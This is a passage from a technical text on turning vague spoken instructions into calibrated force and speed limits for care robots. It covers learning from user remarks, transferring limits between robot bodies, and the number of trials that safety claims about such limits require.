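The first products add up to 0.42, so a limit of 0.3 m/s now has a probability of 0.18 / 0.42, or 42.9%. After the second remark, that probability rises to 0.386 / 0.557, or about 69%. The chance that 0.3 m/s is still too fast is 7.7%. If going too fast is nine times as bad as going too slowly, as in the earlier bath example, the robot can accept a risk of up to 10%, so it should travel at 0.3 m/s.

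The result depends heavily on how reliable the remarks are. If they are wrong 30% of the time, the same two remarks give 0.3 m/s a probability of only 37%. After the washing result, an engineer might well assume an error rate that high for force.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, which they may not be. In Gao and colleagues' study, 29 of the 41 participants said the sound of the robot's approach had influenced when they stopped it. Someone who says "too fast" because the motors are loud will probably say it again at a lower speed, and the robot will become increasingly confident of the wrong limit.

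Equal starting probabilities are rarely the best choice, because other people's preferences are informative. Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, calculated a starting force limit for each part of the body:

starting limit = 0.7 × pain limit × acceptance

The pain limits came from earlier research, and the acceptance scores came from a survey of 98 adults, who marked where they would let a robot touch them. A body part's acceptance score is the number of times people chose it, divided by the number for the most popular part. If a part's pain limit is 100 N (a made-up figure) and people chose it half as often as the most popular part, its force limit is 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 N = 35 N. This is a sensible way to rank body parts, but willingness to be touched somewhere isn't the same as tolerance for force there, and 70% of a pain limit may be far from comfortable.

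Their robot then adjusts the limits based on the user's remarks. If the user says "My stomach hurts a bit", for example, it slightly lowers the limit for the abdomen. When the arm touches several places at once, reducing the force on one can increase it on another, so the robot also learns which to protect first. To do this, it backs away and tries different priorities in a simulation, which took 52 seconds on average. Seven of eight volunteers preferred this to a simpler method, though none of them had visible mobility limitations.

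### Which evidence to collect

Remarks are only one way to learn about a person's limits.

| Evidence | Example | What the robot learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative remark | "a bit slower" | the current speed is probably above the limit | the size of the change is vague |
| Comparison of two motions | "I preferred the second one" | which setting is better | both may be uncomfortable |
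| Physical correction | pushing the arm away | a direction and an amount | the cause could be force, speed or distance |
| Direct question | "Is this speed all right?" | whether one setting is acceptable | it interrupts the person |

Comparisons work well when there are few settings to learn. Chappuis, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024), in *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots*, had 25 people shake a four-legged robot's front foot. After each pair of handshakes, the participants chose the one they preferred, and software updated its estimate of the height, frequency and stiffness they liked. It assumed that:

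P(choose A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R is how much the person likes each handshake. If R is the same for both, the person picks A half the time, and if R is 1 higher for A, the person picks A about 73% of the time. This allows for inconsistent answers, as the 10% error rate does in the speed example. After ten choices, 19 people were happy with the resulting handshake, five were neutral and one was displeased. Participants preferred it to slightly altered versions 71.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

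The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of settings and situations. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a kitchen robot. Covering every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons, but participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes to prevent exhaustion. Participants found commenting freely on the robot less mentally and physically demanding than filling in a questionnaire, although the comments took about six minutes and the questionnaire about four.

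Free-form comments can also reveal when a limit applies. A person who says "that scared me, it's too fast!" may object to the robot's speed only when it approaches them, not when it crosses the kitchen. Shankar and colleagues had a language model turn comments into rules, such as keeping a medium distance by default and a large one when approaching the person's side. Participants and occupational therapists mostly approved of the rules. But the rules only specify levels such as low, medium and high, so someone still has to assign a speed or distance to each level. The participants also never tried their settings on a real robot.

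Physical corrections are hard to interpret because people may resist a movement they like. In the handshake study, even with the settings people preferred, the height of the actual movement differed from the robot's plan by 49% on average, and happier people tended to deviate more. Chappuis and colleagues suggest that people like some resistance in a handshake. A robot that treated every deviation as a correction would have changed settings that people enjoyed. Many people who need a care robot also can't correct it physically, because they can't push its arm away.

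Reaction time can also bias the evidence. Gao and colleagues recorded where their robot came to rest, so their distances also reflect how far it moved while people pressed the button and it came to a stop. At 0.4 m/s, a delay of half a second brings the robot 20 cm closer. If a robot treats its final position as the person's limit, it will come too close next time.

When a robot asks a user about its touch, it should ask for a description rather than a force in newtons. Madan and colleagues had 11 people either describe how a robot's touch felt or say how much to change the force in newtons. Ten preferred to describe it, and they found this significantly less mentally demanding. A robot could ask "softer, firmer or the same?" and have its software calculate the change in force.

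### When a question is worth the interruption

Earlier robots mainly asked which object or task the person meant. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) had a language model plan each command 15 times, changing the examples in the prompt and the order of the objects. If the plans varied a lot, the system treated the command as uncertain. For "pick a block", the model might choose the yellow, red and blue blocks on different attempts. When a command was uncertain, the system checked whether the robot could do the task and, if so, asked the user for more information.

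With its best model, CLARA correctly classified 71% of commands as clear, ambiguous or impossible, compared with 51% and 53% for two other methods using the same model. But Park and colleagues set the cut-off so that a fifth of the clear commands in their reference set counted as uncertain, and a robot with that setting would ask many unnecessary questions.

Checking whether a model's answers vary is less useful for magnitudes, because it can give the same wrong answer every time. Claude Haiku returned 0.50 every time for four different degree words, so a system like CLARA might classify "slightly" as clear. BRIDGE instead uses its model to classify directly whether a remark is clear enough to act on. Wang and colleagues report how often BRIDGE generated a clarifying question, but not how often one was needed.

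For a magnitude, it makes more sense to calculate how the user's answer would change what the robot does. In the earlier example, after the person said "too fast" at 0.4 m/s, limits of 0.2 and 0.3 m/s were equally likely. Suppose each trip carries a penalty of 1 point for every 0.1 m/s below the person's limit and 9 points for every 0.1 m/s above it. Without more information, the robot should travel at 0.2 m/s, with an expected penalty of 0.86 points per trip. If it tries 0.3 m/s and asks "Is this all right?", it can keep that speed after a yes and return to 0.2 m/s after a no. The expected penalty for later trips falls to 0.73 points.

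The question therefore saves 0.13 points per trip. If the interruption and the risk of an unpleasant trial together lose 5 points, the robot must make at least 39 more trips to recover them. Asking is therefore worthwhile for a robot that brings drinks every day, but not for one visiting for an afternoon.

After the person says yes to 0.3 m/s, asking about 0.4 m/s would not help the robot choose a speed, because with these penalties and a 10% error rate, 0.3 m/s remains the best speed whichever answer the person gives.

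Timing also affects how much a question burdens the user. Participants in the BRIDGE study tended to watch the robot first, then make frequent changes 15% to 30% of the way through a task, so the end of the first wipe would be a natural moment to ask. If someone says "that hurts", the robot should lift the cloth before asking anything.

Questions also give the user some control, a benefit the calculation leaves out. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes that people value control over how a robot physically assists them and can feel that a fully autonomous one reduces their agency. Some people may want the robot to ask even when it could guess correctly.

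### How a learned setting goes wrong

Silence is much weaker evidence than "fine". Suppose people speak up only half the time when the robot is too fast, and stay silent 95% of the time when its speed is comfortable. If the person in the example says nothing at 0.3 m/s, the probability that this is their limit is 54% instead of 69%. The chance that it is too fast is 28%, almost four times as high as after "fine". Someone who is asleep, has trouble speaking or doesn't want to make a fuss may stay silent at any speed, in which case their silence carries no information. A robot shouldn't press harder or move faster just because nobody complained.

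A user's threshold can also change. *Design and Massaging Force Analysis of Wearable Flexible Single Point Massager* describes three volunteers who wore a massager on the forearm for two minutes at each of three strengths. At the strongest setting, one began to feel slight pain near the end, although the setting hadn't changed. A force that is comfortable for the first wipe may hurt by the twentieth. Madan and colleagues add that comfort depends on posture, clothing and fatigue.

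One remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Before each new session, the robot could average its learned probabilities with its original ones, weighted 80% and 20% (invented figures). In the speed example, this raises the chance that 0.3 m/s is too fast from 7.7% to 10.2%, just enough to make 0.2 m/s the better starting speed. A single "fine" from the user at 0.3 m/s would then make that the starting speed again. A remark like "I'm sore today" should take effect immediately, but only for that day. *Drive My Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes a driver's lasting preferences from short-term instructions about style in automated cars.

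Preferences can also loosen as people get used to a robot. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) found signs that this can happen within about 30 minutes, though all the participants had a technical background and the robot never failed or changed its behaviour suddenly. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) describes a long-term study in which people let a robot come closer over the first one or two sessions, then kept a fairly steady preferred distance. Limits learned at a first meeting may therefore be too cautious, so the robot can offer to come closer or move faster a few sessions later.

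A setting can also be used on the wrong person. *Construction and Application of a Tactile Somatosensory Comfort Model for Scrubbing Tasks* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a bathing robot with a nylon brush. In early tests, volunteers found forces between 0.5 and 3 N most comfortable. The researchers then rescaled the comfort ratings to even out individual differences and fitted a single formula, which gave one best setting for everyone, 1.68 N at 3.6 cm/s. Heart measurements suggested that 20 healthy volunteers found this setting relaxing, so it is a good first guess. But a person who is most comfortable at 0.5 N would get more than three times that force. In a shared home, the robot should store each person's limits separately and return to a cautious starting value when it isn't sure who it is touching.

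A limit learned from one person may not hold for that person under different conditions. Comfortable distance depends on speed, so a distance learned at 0.3 m/s may be too short at 0.6 m/s.

BRIDGE applies its threefold cap to each remark separately, and the changes accumulate, so three requests for "much harder" could multiply the force by 27. Wang and colleagues describe an overall speed cap of 10 cm/s but no overall cap on force. The person may not notice the total change, because each request is relative to the last stroke, not the first.

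A hard limit stops the drift before it causes injury, but the force can become uncomfortable well below that limit. The robot can track the total change and say, "This is now three times as firm as when we started. Shall I go on?" It should begin the next wash at a force the person has called comfortable, which may be lower than the last one they asked for.

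## Moving a calibrated instruction to another robot body

Suppose a bathing robot learns that a person likes being wiped with 3 N of force at 3 cm/s, and then it breaks down. The replacement has a heavier arm and different fingers. The person's skin hasn't changed, so 3 N and 3 cm/s are still the right targets, but the old robot's motor commands may produce a very different force and speed on the new one.

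Other settings should change with the body. Which settings should change depends on whether the word describes an effect on someone or something else, or what the robot itself can do. The choice between human and robot scales depends on the same distinction.

| Instruction | What stays the same | What changes with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| "Wipe my arm gently" | force and pressure on the skin, speed of the stroke | motor commands, approach speed |
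| "Don't let my tea get too hot" | temperature of the tea | the sensor and its error |
| "Pick up the egg gently" | strength of the shell | minimum grasp force, which depends on the fingers |
| "Don't carry anything too heavy" | share of the robot's payload | limit in kilograms |
| "Don't stretch too far" | share of the robot's reach | distance in centimetres |
| "Walk at an easy pace" | speed relative to leg length | speed in m/s |

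If "too heavy" starts at half the payload, for example, the limit is 1.5 kg for an arm that can lift 3 kg and 5 kg for one that can lift 10 kg.

Keeping the same force limit on another robot can mean changing its approach speed. In an earlier example, a limit of 10 N on a forearm that couldn't recoil allowed a 10 kg robot arm to approach at 1.6 cm/s. The peak force in that case grows with the square root of the robot arm's effective mass, so a 20 kg arm has to slow to 1.1 cm/s. At the original speed, its peak force would be about 14 N.

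### Walking pace and leg length

The Froude number relates walking speed to leg length:

Fr = v² / (g × L)

Here v is the speed, L is the leg length and g is gravity (9.8 m/s²). *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* explains that William Froude devised the number to compare ships of different sizes. The zoologist Robert McNeill Alexander later applied it to animals, on the principle that similar bodies move the same way when their Froude numbers match.

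A person with 0.9 m legs who walks at 1.4 m/s has a Froude number of 1.4² / (9.8 × 0.9), or 0.22. A robot with 0.3 m legs has the same Froude number at √(0.22 × 9.8 × 0.3), or about 0.8 m/s. That is a reasonable first guess for "walk at an easy pace" if the robot is walking alone.

If the person says "keep up with me", the robot still needs to go at 1.4 m/s, because the person's speed is now the target. At 0.8 m/s it would be 36 m behind after a minute. At 1.4 m/s its Froude number is 0.67. According to *Vaulting mechanics successfully predict decrease in walk–run transition speed with incline*, adults switch from walking to running at a Froude number of about 0.5, which is 1.2 m/s for 0.3 m legs, so the robot would probably need a faster gait, such as a trot. If it doesn't have one, it should tell the person that it can't keep up.

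The Froude number is less useful for "as fast as you can". Under Froude scaling, speed would rise steadily with size, but *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed* points out that animals' top running speeds don't. Speed also depends on design. *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* (2026) derives the same square-root rule for two-legged robots, yet the two robots it compares reached different speeds even after allowing for their size. An engineer should therefore treat 0.8 m/s as a starting value and watch how the robot walks.

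### One output, several speeds

Engineers often train one VLA policy on data from several robots. The robots make movements of different sizes, so the software first rescales each dataset to a common range. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation*, describe the method that OpenVLA, a widely used open policy, applies. For each direction of movement, it finds the 1st and 99th percentiles in the dataset, q01 and q99, and maps them to −1 and 1:

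output = 2 × (movement − q01) / (q99 − q01) − 1

It cuts off anything beyond the two ends. When the policy runs, the software reverses the formula with the percentiles for the robot in use:

movement = q01 + (output + 1) / 2 × (q99 − q01)

Duan and colleagues don't list the percentiles, so suppose they are −1 and +1 cm for robot A and −4 and +4 cm for robot B, and that both robots take five commands a second. An output of 0.5 then moves A's hand 0.5 cm per command, or 2.5 cm/s, and B's hand 2 cm per command, or 10 cm/s. If the network has learned to output 0.5 for "slowly", B moves four times as fast as A when given that word. A multiplier like TempoBridge's 0.7 doesn't remove the difference, because it slows both robots by 30%. OpenVLA also chooses among 256 values from −1 to 1, so A's hand can't move faster than 5 cm/s in that direction, whatever the wording.

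Duan and colleagues show that an upward movement scaled with one dataset's percentiles can even become a downward one when it is converted back with another's. Suppose outputs run from −1 to 1 and the vertical range in the first dataset is −1 to +3 cm. A rise of 0.5 cm then becomes an output of −0.25. If the second robot's range is −2 to +2 cm, the same output lowers its hand by 0.5 cm. On a bathing arm with a stiffness of 5 N/cm, a command meant to reduce the force on the skin by 2.5 N would increase it by 2.5 N.

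The same error can occur on a single robot. *FAN* (2026), a study of policies that keep learning, notes that changing the reference statistics changes a prediction's physical meaning. An engineer who adds new recordings and recalculates the percentiles could therefore alter the speed of "slowly" without changing the network.

Duan and colleagues suggest splitting each movement into a direction and a size, and rescaling the size the same way for every robot during shared training. In simulated tests with mixed data, this raised the success rate by 10.3 percentage points. They designed the method to help robots share skills, but a separate number for size would also make it easier to check which speed an output represents.

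Some navigation policies are designed to scale a robot's speed to its maximum. The one in *Embodiment-Agnostic Navigation Policy Trained with Visual Demonstrations* (2024) plans a path in standard units, then multiplies it by a factor based on the robot's maximum velocity. If one robot's top speed is twice another's, it covers twice the distance in the same time. This makes sense for crossing an empty hall, but a robot moving beside someone needs to match that person's pace.

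Speeds learned from human demonstrations can also change when transferred to a robot. *Traj2Action* (2025) got its best results, a success rate of 76%, by sampling human movements 30 times a second and robot movements 10 times a second, because people move much faster than robots. A hand moving at 30 cm/s covers 1 cm between samples, and the robot takes a tenth of a second to cover the same distance, so it moves at 10 cm/s. A movement that a person makes "slowly" would also become three times slower.

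Gripper commands vary even more. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) describes one robot whose gripper takes commands from 0 to 100 and another that reports its opening in millimetres. Its software converts both to a shared scale where 0 is fully open and 1 is fully closed. But "half closed" still leaves a 4 cm gap on a gripper that opens to 8 cm and a 5.5 cm gap on one that opens to 11 cm. The wider gripper doesn't touch a 5 cm cup. The narrower one has a target gap 1 cm smaller than the cup, so at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m it squeezes with 20 N.

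### Forces too small to produce or measure

The new robot may also be unable to apply the force the word requires. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (Kang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the lowest force several grippers can control.

| Gripper | Lowest controllable force |
|---|---|
| Franka Hand | 30 N |
| Robotiq 2F-85 | 20 N |
| xArm Gripper G2 | 10 N |
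| WSG-50 | 5 N |
| OnRobot RG2 | 3 N |
| Flexiv Grav | 1 N |
| TF-Gripper (their own design) | 0.45 N |

The cracker box in the earlier grasping example needed about 2 N. Only the last two grippers could be set to that force, and the Franka Hand's minimum is 15 times as high. An engineer can work around this limit by adding fingertip sensors and controlling the fingers' position instead. *ForceBand* (2026) did this with a Robotiq gripper, but because the gripper responds late, its controller first closes every grasp to a fixed 5 N, regardless of the instruction. That is more than twice the force the cracker box needed.

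Friction in gears and belts sets the lower limit on grip force in many designs. Suppose friction in the gripper can absorb up to 1 N. If the motor pushes with 0.5 N, the fingers don't press at all. If it pushes with 1.5 N, the force at the fingertips can be anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5 N, depending on whether the fingers were closing or being pushed open. This gripper can't reliably apply a target force of 0.5 N without a sensor at the fingertips.

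Kang and colleagues measured such effects on their gripper. When they calibrated it only with rising force, it was off by up to 1 N at a 5 N target as the force fell. Calibrating in both directions brought the average error within 7%. The force also drifted by about 9% after 20 minutes of use as the motor warmed up, but by less than 4% when the software corrected for temperature.

Sensor noise can make a small target just as meaningless. Suppose the readings vary around the true force with a standard deviation of 1 N. A robot touching nothing will get a reading of 0.5 N or more about 31% of the time, so one reading can't show whether it has reached a 0.5 N target. By a common rule of thumb, the noise floor, or the smallest force the robot can reliably detect, is three standard deviations, here 3 N. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 N and the floor to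 0.3 N, but takes a second at 100 readings a second. Averaging also can't remove a steady error, such as readings that are always 0.5 N too high.

Waiting for readings creates another problem, because the fingers keep moving:

extra force = closing speed × delay × stiffness

Wu and colleagues' real robot runs its force loop 20 times a second, so it can react up to 50 ms late. At 2 cm/s and a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, their simulator's default for a Franka gripper, a 50 ms delay adds 0.02 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 2 N, so a robot set to stop at 0.5 N would reach 2.5 N. The table repeats the calculation for other delays at the same speed and stiffness.

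| Source of delay | Delay | Extra force | Fastest closing speed for 0.5 N extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller running 500 times a second | 2 ms | 0.08 N | 12.5 cm/s |
| Controller running 30 times a second | 33 ms | 1.3 N | 0.75 cm/s |
| Controller running 20 times a second | 50 ms | 2 N | 0.5 cm/s |
| VLA policy computing its next movement | 200 ms | 8 N | 0.13 cm/s |

The 500 and 30 are the hardware limits for the arm and the gripper in *In-the-Wild Compliant Manipulation with UMI-FT* (2026). Even on a fast robot, then, the gripper can be slower than the arm. The 200 ms is the upper end of the delay that Wu and colleagues report for their policy. Because of this delay, a separate controller should handle the force.

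A soft object reduces the extra force because it compresses too. If the object's stiffness is 500 N/m, the combined stiffness is 1 / (1/2,000 + 1/500), or 400 N/m, and a 50 ms delay adds only 0.4 N. Passing a test on a sponge therefore doesn't show that a robot can hold an egg without cracking it.

### How much force control survives the move

The gap in grip force between "firmly" and "gently" shrank for all four policies that Wu and colleagues measured on a real gripper, including the one in the earlier table. The policies differ mainly in how they use touch data. The table below shows grip force averaged over three objects.

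| Policy input | Simulation, "firmly" / "gently" | Ratio | Real robot, "firmly" / "gently" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force readings, first version | 19.2 / 7.0 N | 2.7 | 11.5 / 8.6 N | 1.3 |
| Force readings, second version | 19.8 / 7.7 N | 2.6 | 9.5 / 5.7 N | 1.7 |
| Movement of markers in the fingertip | 20.2 / 7.7 N | 2.6 | 15.6 / 9.4 N | 1.7 |
| Images of the fingertip surface | 19.9 / 8.1 N | 2.5 | 14.1 / 9.4 N | 1.5 |

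Success rates showed little of this loss. Across eight policies, success rates in simulation and on the real robot had a correlation of 0.998. Changing the gripper can also lower the success rate, as it did on one simulated arm in Tabero.

Some of the loss can come from the sensors. *Training Tactile Sensors to Learn Force Sensing from Each Other* (2025) took a network that estimates force from images of a soft fingertip and used it on fingertips with different marker patterns. The errors ranged from 1.2 N to more than 4.8 N. Translating the images from one pattern to another reduced the largest error to below 1 N, but an error close to 1 N would still exceed a 0.5 N target. Whole tasks are also hard to transfer. In *TactX* (2026), policies that used a shared representation of touch succeeded 45.9% of the time after being moved to a different touch sensor, compared with 27.5% for vision alone.

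Physical units offer a more direct route. Atar, Huang and Yip (2026), in *Transferring Contact, Not Just Motion*, tied the fingertips of different robot hands to a force sensor and learned to convert each hand's own signals to joint torque, the twisting force at a joint. Their controller can then use the same fingertip force as the target for every hand. For a finger with one joint:

torque = fingertip force × distance from joint to fingertip

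A fingertip force of 2 N requires a torque of 0.16 N·m on a finger 8 cm long but only 0.10 N·m on one 5 cm long. Copying the longer finger's torque to the shorter one would produce 3.2 N. The controller responds to excess force only by opening the fingers, so a force correction can't push them further into the object.

Grip force can also transfer from a person's hand to a robot's. *GIFT* (2026) trained a robot hand without touch sensors on recordings from a sensing glove. Two versions of the policy each held a cup in all 25 attempts, but the one that learned from the glove's force data squeezed with a median force of 1.20 N, compared with 2.55 N for the other. The test compared only the two policies, so it doesn't establish how close either came to the person's grip.

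### How much speed control survives the move

Even motion through the air can transfer poorly from one arm to another. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) recorded a movement on one Franka arm and sent the same commands to a second. The arms were the same model, made two years apart, but the average position error rose from 6.3 mm to 32.6 mm.

They then compared two kinds of policy. One outputs commands for the arm's controller, as most policies do. The other outputs the movement that the hand should make, and a simple formula turns it into a command for the particular arm:

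command = W × movement + b

The software finds W and b from about a minute of small random movements on the new arm. For example, if the arm moves 0.8 cm for every 1 cm commanded, W is 1.25 and b is zero. The software keeps adjusting both values while the robot works.

| Change | Policy that outputs commands | Policy that outputs movements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% |
| Another arm of the same model | 18% | 84% |
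| Trained on a UR5 arm, run on a Franka | 0% | 92% |
| Controller stiffness halved | 25% | 95% |
| Controller stiffness raised by half | 0% | 100% |
| Box weighs 530 g instead of 90 g | 0% | 92% |

The UR5 row comes from a task of sweeping a cloth across a table, and the other rows from lifting a box onto a desk. These success rates don't show how accurately the arm kept to a speed. In one timed test, the researchers sent movements twice as often, and the arm finished in 8.1 seconds instead of 12.4, only 1.5 times as fast.

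The method could be dangerous when the robot touches skin. With the heavy box, the hand rose less than planned, so the software increased the command. If a person's forearm blocks the hand, the same adjustment could make the robot push harder. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a movement doesn't specify a force and suggest predicting a target force as well. Until someone has tested that, an engineer should stop the adjustment at first contact and let a force controller take over. The same caution applies to *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026), in which the policy itself learns how a controller behaves from a short history of commanded and achieved movements.

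Walking robots have done better, partly because their controllers usually take a speed in m/s. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) ran one policy on two real four-legged robots that it hadn't trained on. Its speed errors were within about 10% of those of controllers trained for each robot, and neither robot fell in 20 one-minute trials. In simulation, *Multi-Loco* (2025) found that how well its policy followed speed commands differed by 0.2% to 4.1% between a new four-legged robot and a familiar one. Transfer is harder when the bodies differ more. The policy in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained on 817 simulated bodies, then transferred to a real four-legged robot and, less well, to a real humanoid.

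These results concern the last step, which turns a speed in m/s into leg movement. A separate step is still needed to determine whether "slowly" means 0.4 or 0.8 m/s.

### Recalibrating the new robot

An engineer can recalibrate a replacement robot in four steps:

1. Fix the absolute limits. Enter the limits for force, pressure, temperature and speed near people before the robot moves. Recalculate the approach speed from the new arm's effective mass and the area of its pad.
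2. Measure the noise floor and the delay. Record the force readings while the robot touches nothing, both still and moving, and again after 20 minutes of use. Then press on a force gauge with slowly rising and falling commands to find the friction, and time how long the robot takes to respond.
3. Collect a few reference contacts. Press on the gauge several times at each of a few forces in the range that the words will use, and fit a correction. *Hoi!* (2025) does this for a gripper by squeezing a force sensor and relating the readings to motor current. For grasping, also measure the minimum force for five to ten everyday objects, since Shang and colleagues found that a few such examples can convey the gripper's properties to a language model.
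4. Repeat the word tests. Check that stronger words still produce larger forces and speeds, measured at the hand, and that the differences are large enough to notice. Then ask the user to try the mildest settings first.

Suppose the replacement bathing arm produces 2.9, 5.3 and 7.7 N on the gauge when given commands of 2, 4 and 6 N. The measured force is then 1.2 times the command plus 0.5 N, so the robot needs a command of about 2.1 N to wipe with the 3 N that the person likes. The old command of 3 N would produce 4.1 N.

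Suppose also that the smallest change the new sensor can reliably detect is 0.6 N. On the old robot, "slightly harder" added 10%, which would be 0.3 N on the new one. The engineer could raise the step to 20%, or 0.6 N, bringing the force to 3.6 N, and check whether the person still calls the change slight.

The delay may also limit the approach speed. With a 50 ms delay and a contact stiffness of 5 N/cm, the arm must approach at 2 cm/s or slower to keep the extra force below 0.5 N. If the arm's effective mass is 20 kg, the 10 N impact limit is stricter and lowers the maximum speed to 1.1 cm/s.

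The engineer should also retest stopping and recovery, because research on shared policies offers little help with them. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) sorted 21 groups of methods by the main work they leave to be done on a new robot, and put none in the category for safety and recovery. They take this as a sign that the field has neglected the problem, not solved it. They also want researchers to report the adaptation work behind a success rate. For a care robot, that record could include the force gauge readings, so the next engineer can tell whether a change in "gently" comes from the person or a worn gripper.

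## Testing the calibration and tracing errors in use

A force gauge can confirm that a robot presses with the 3 N its software requested, but not that the user would call 3 N gentle. Testing the calibration therefore requires people as well as instruments. It also requires several checks, because a robot can pass most of them and still hurt someone.

Suppose an engineer tests a bathing arm with eight phrases from three starting forces, and repeats each combination ten times. That makes 240 strokes, or two hours at 30 seconds each. A padded force plate can measure most of them, and volunteers can judge a smaller set on their own forearms, starting with the mildest.

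| Check | What to measure | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Order of words | mean force for each phrase | a stronger word produces the same force or less |
| Size of the gaps | whether volunteers can tell which of two strokes was firmer | neighbouring words feel the same |
| Absolute agreement | the robot's force for a word against the force the panel gives that word | the robot is further from the panel's median than a typical volunteer |
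| Near-synonyms | ratio of forces for pairs such as "gently" and "lightly" | the ratio is much larger than the panel's |
| Starting state | the same phrases from a low, a middle and a high force | order or gaps disappear from one of the starts |
| Peaks | highest reading in every stroke | a peak breaks a limit or is far above the mean |

Volunteers shouldn't know which phrase the robot received. Some strokes should repeat the previous force exactly, because in the BRIDGE study some people reported changes in pressure that the robot never made. To test whether a volunteer can feel the difference between two forces, the engineer can give them 20 pairs of strokes and ask which stroke in each pair was firmer. Someone who felt no difference would have only about a 2% chance of picking the firmer stroke 15 or more times.

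These made-up results for four phrases show how the checks can disagree:

| Phrase | Panel's median | Robot's mean, starting from 1 N | Robot's mean, starting from 5 N | Highest peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very gently" | 2 N | 2.6 N | 3.7 N | 4.5 N |
| "gently" | 3 N | 3.9 N | 3.9 N | 11 N |
| "lightly" | 3 N | 6.5 N | 6.5 N | 8.1 N |
| "firmly" | 6 N | 7.8 N | 7.8 N | 9.4 N |

"Very gently", "gently" and "firmly" are in the right order from both starting forces. But from 5 N, the gap between "very gently" and "gently" shrinks from 1.3 N to 0.2 N, much as Claude Haiku compressed its degree words at high starting values. From 1 N, all three phrases are 30% too strong, so dividing the force by 1.3 would correct them. That correction would still leave "lightly" at 5 N, although the panel doesn't distinguish between "lightly" and "gently". The trained policy in Tabero had a nearly fourfold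 gap between those two words. The highest peak force came with "gently" and was almost three times the mean for that word.

Rewordings and starting values are worth testing when a language model supplies the numbers. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys outright failures and cases where a model seems to do well but its performance is unstable. Early information in a prompt can bias the answer towards it, and logically equivalent wordings can produce different answers. Old information also interferes with newer updates much more in models than in people. A bathing robot could therefore respond to "slightly softer" by adjusting the force from five minutes ago instead of the current force. To test for this, the engineer can change the force ten times in one conversation, then check which value the model starts from.

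Song and colleagues add that such biases often return in a new context after developers have reduced them elsewhere. The engineer should therefore repeat the checks whenever the model or its prompt changes.

### Why task success hides these errors

Most robot experiments count a run as a success if the object ends up in the right place. Any grip force that holds the object without breaking it can meet that standard. Suppose a steel mug slips below 4 N and survives 100 N. A robot could lift it every time with either 5 N or 95 N. The 5.5 N that crushed the cracker box would probably have lifted a tin of the same weight without marking it.

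Ranking robots by success rate can even put the wrong one first. On tasks that specified "gently", the Tabero policy that ignored the adverb succeeded more often than the ones that obeyed it.

Fragile test objects help only a little. A broken egg shows that the grip was too strong for eggs, but if an egg can survive both 3 N and 10 N, an intact one doesn't show which force the robot used. A box with a force sensor inside records the force throughout the grip. The engineer can then report the share of runs that completed the task and the share that completed it with a force the panel would accept for the word.

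### How many trials a safety claim needs

Ten repeats are often enough to estimate an average. If the force varies between strokes with a standard deviation of 0.5 N, the mean of ten strokes has a standard error of only 0.16 N. Showing that a harmful error is rare takes far more trials.

Suppose a robot damages an object with probability p on each grasp. The chance of n clean grasps in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

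(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 60 clean grasps, the upper bound is 3/60, so the robot could still be damaging one object in 20.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

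Some perfect scores from earlier experiments look less impressive by this standard. The adaptive controller in SAFE lifted all ten eggshells, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. Two walking robots completed 20 one-minute trials without a fall, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%.

The more often the robot acts, the lower the rate must be. If each stroke has a 5% chance of being painful, a wash of 40 strokes has an 87% chance of including at least one painful stroke. At 0.1%, a person washed daily would feel one about every 25 days.

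The rule assumes independent trials, and repeated strokes on one person are not independent. With m strokes per person and a correlation ρ between them, the effective number of trials is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Six strokes on each of ten people make 60 strokes. If ρ is 0.5, they give only as much information as about 17 independent strokes, and the upper bound rises from 5% to about 17%. Adding volunteers would tighten the bound more than adding strokes on the same ten people.

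The engineer should also set the number of trials in advance. If the robot fails on trial 200 and the team changes the software, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier trials tested the old software.

Measuring how close each trial came to the limit can reduce the number of trials needed. If peak forces average 6 N with a standard deviation of 1 N, a few dozen strokes can show that a 15 N limit is nine standard deviations away. But this result applies only to the conditions tested, and doesn't cover a folded cloth, a sensor that comes loose or a hand in the wrong place.

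### Injuries and near misses outside the laboratory

No publicly documented injury seems to have been caused by a robot misreading a vague word. Most known cases involve a missing limit, failed sensing or both.

In July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm at the Moscow Chess Open broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The Washington Times (2022) reports that the robot removed a piece, the boy quickly put another on the same square, and the robot reached for that piece and closed on his finger. Freeing him took about 15 seconds. Sensing apparently failed, since the robot gripped a finger instead of a chess piece. The robot also lacked an effective force limit. A 50-gram piece needs a grip of about 1 N at a friction coefficient of 0.5, so the gripper did not need enough force to break a bone.

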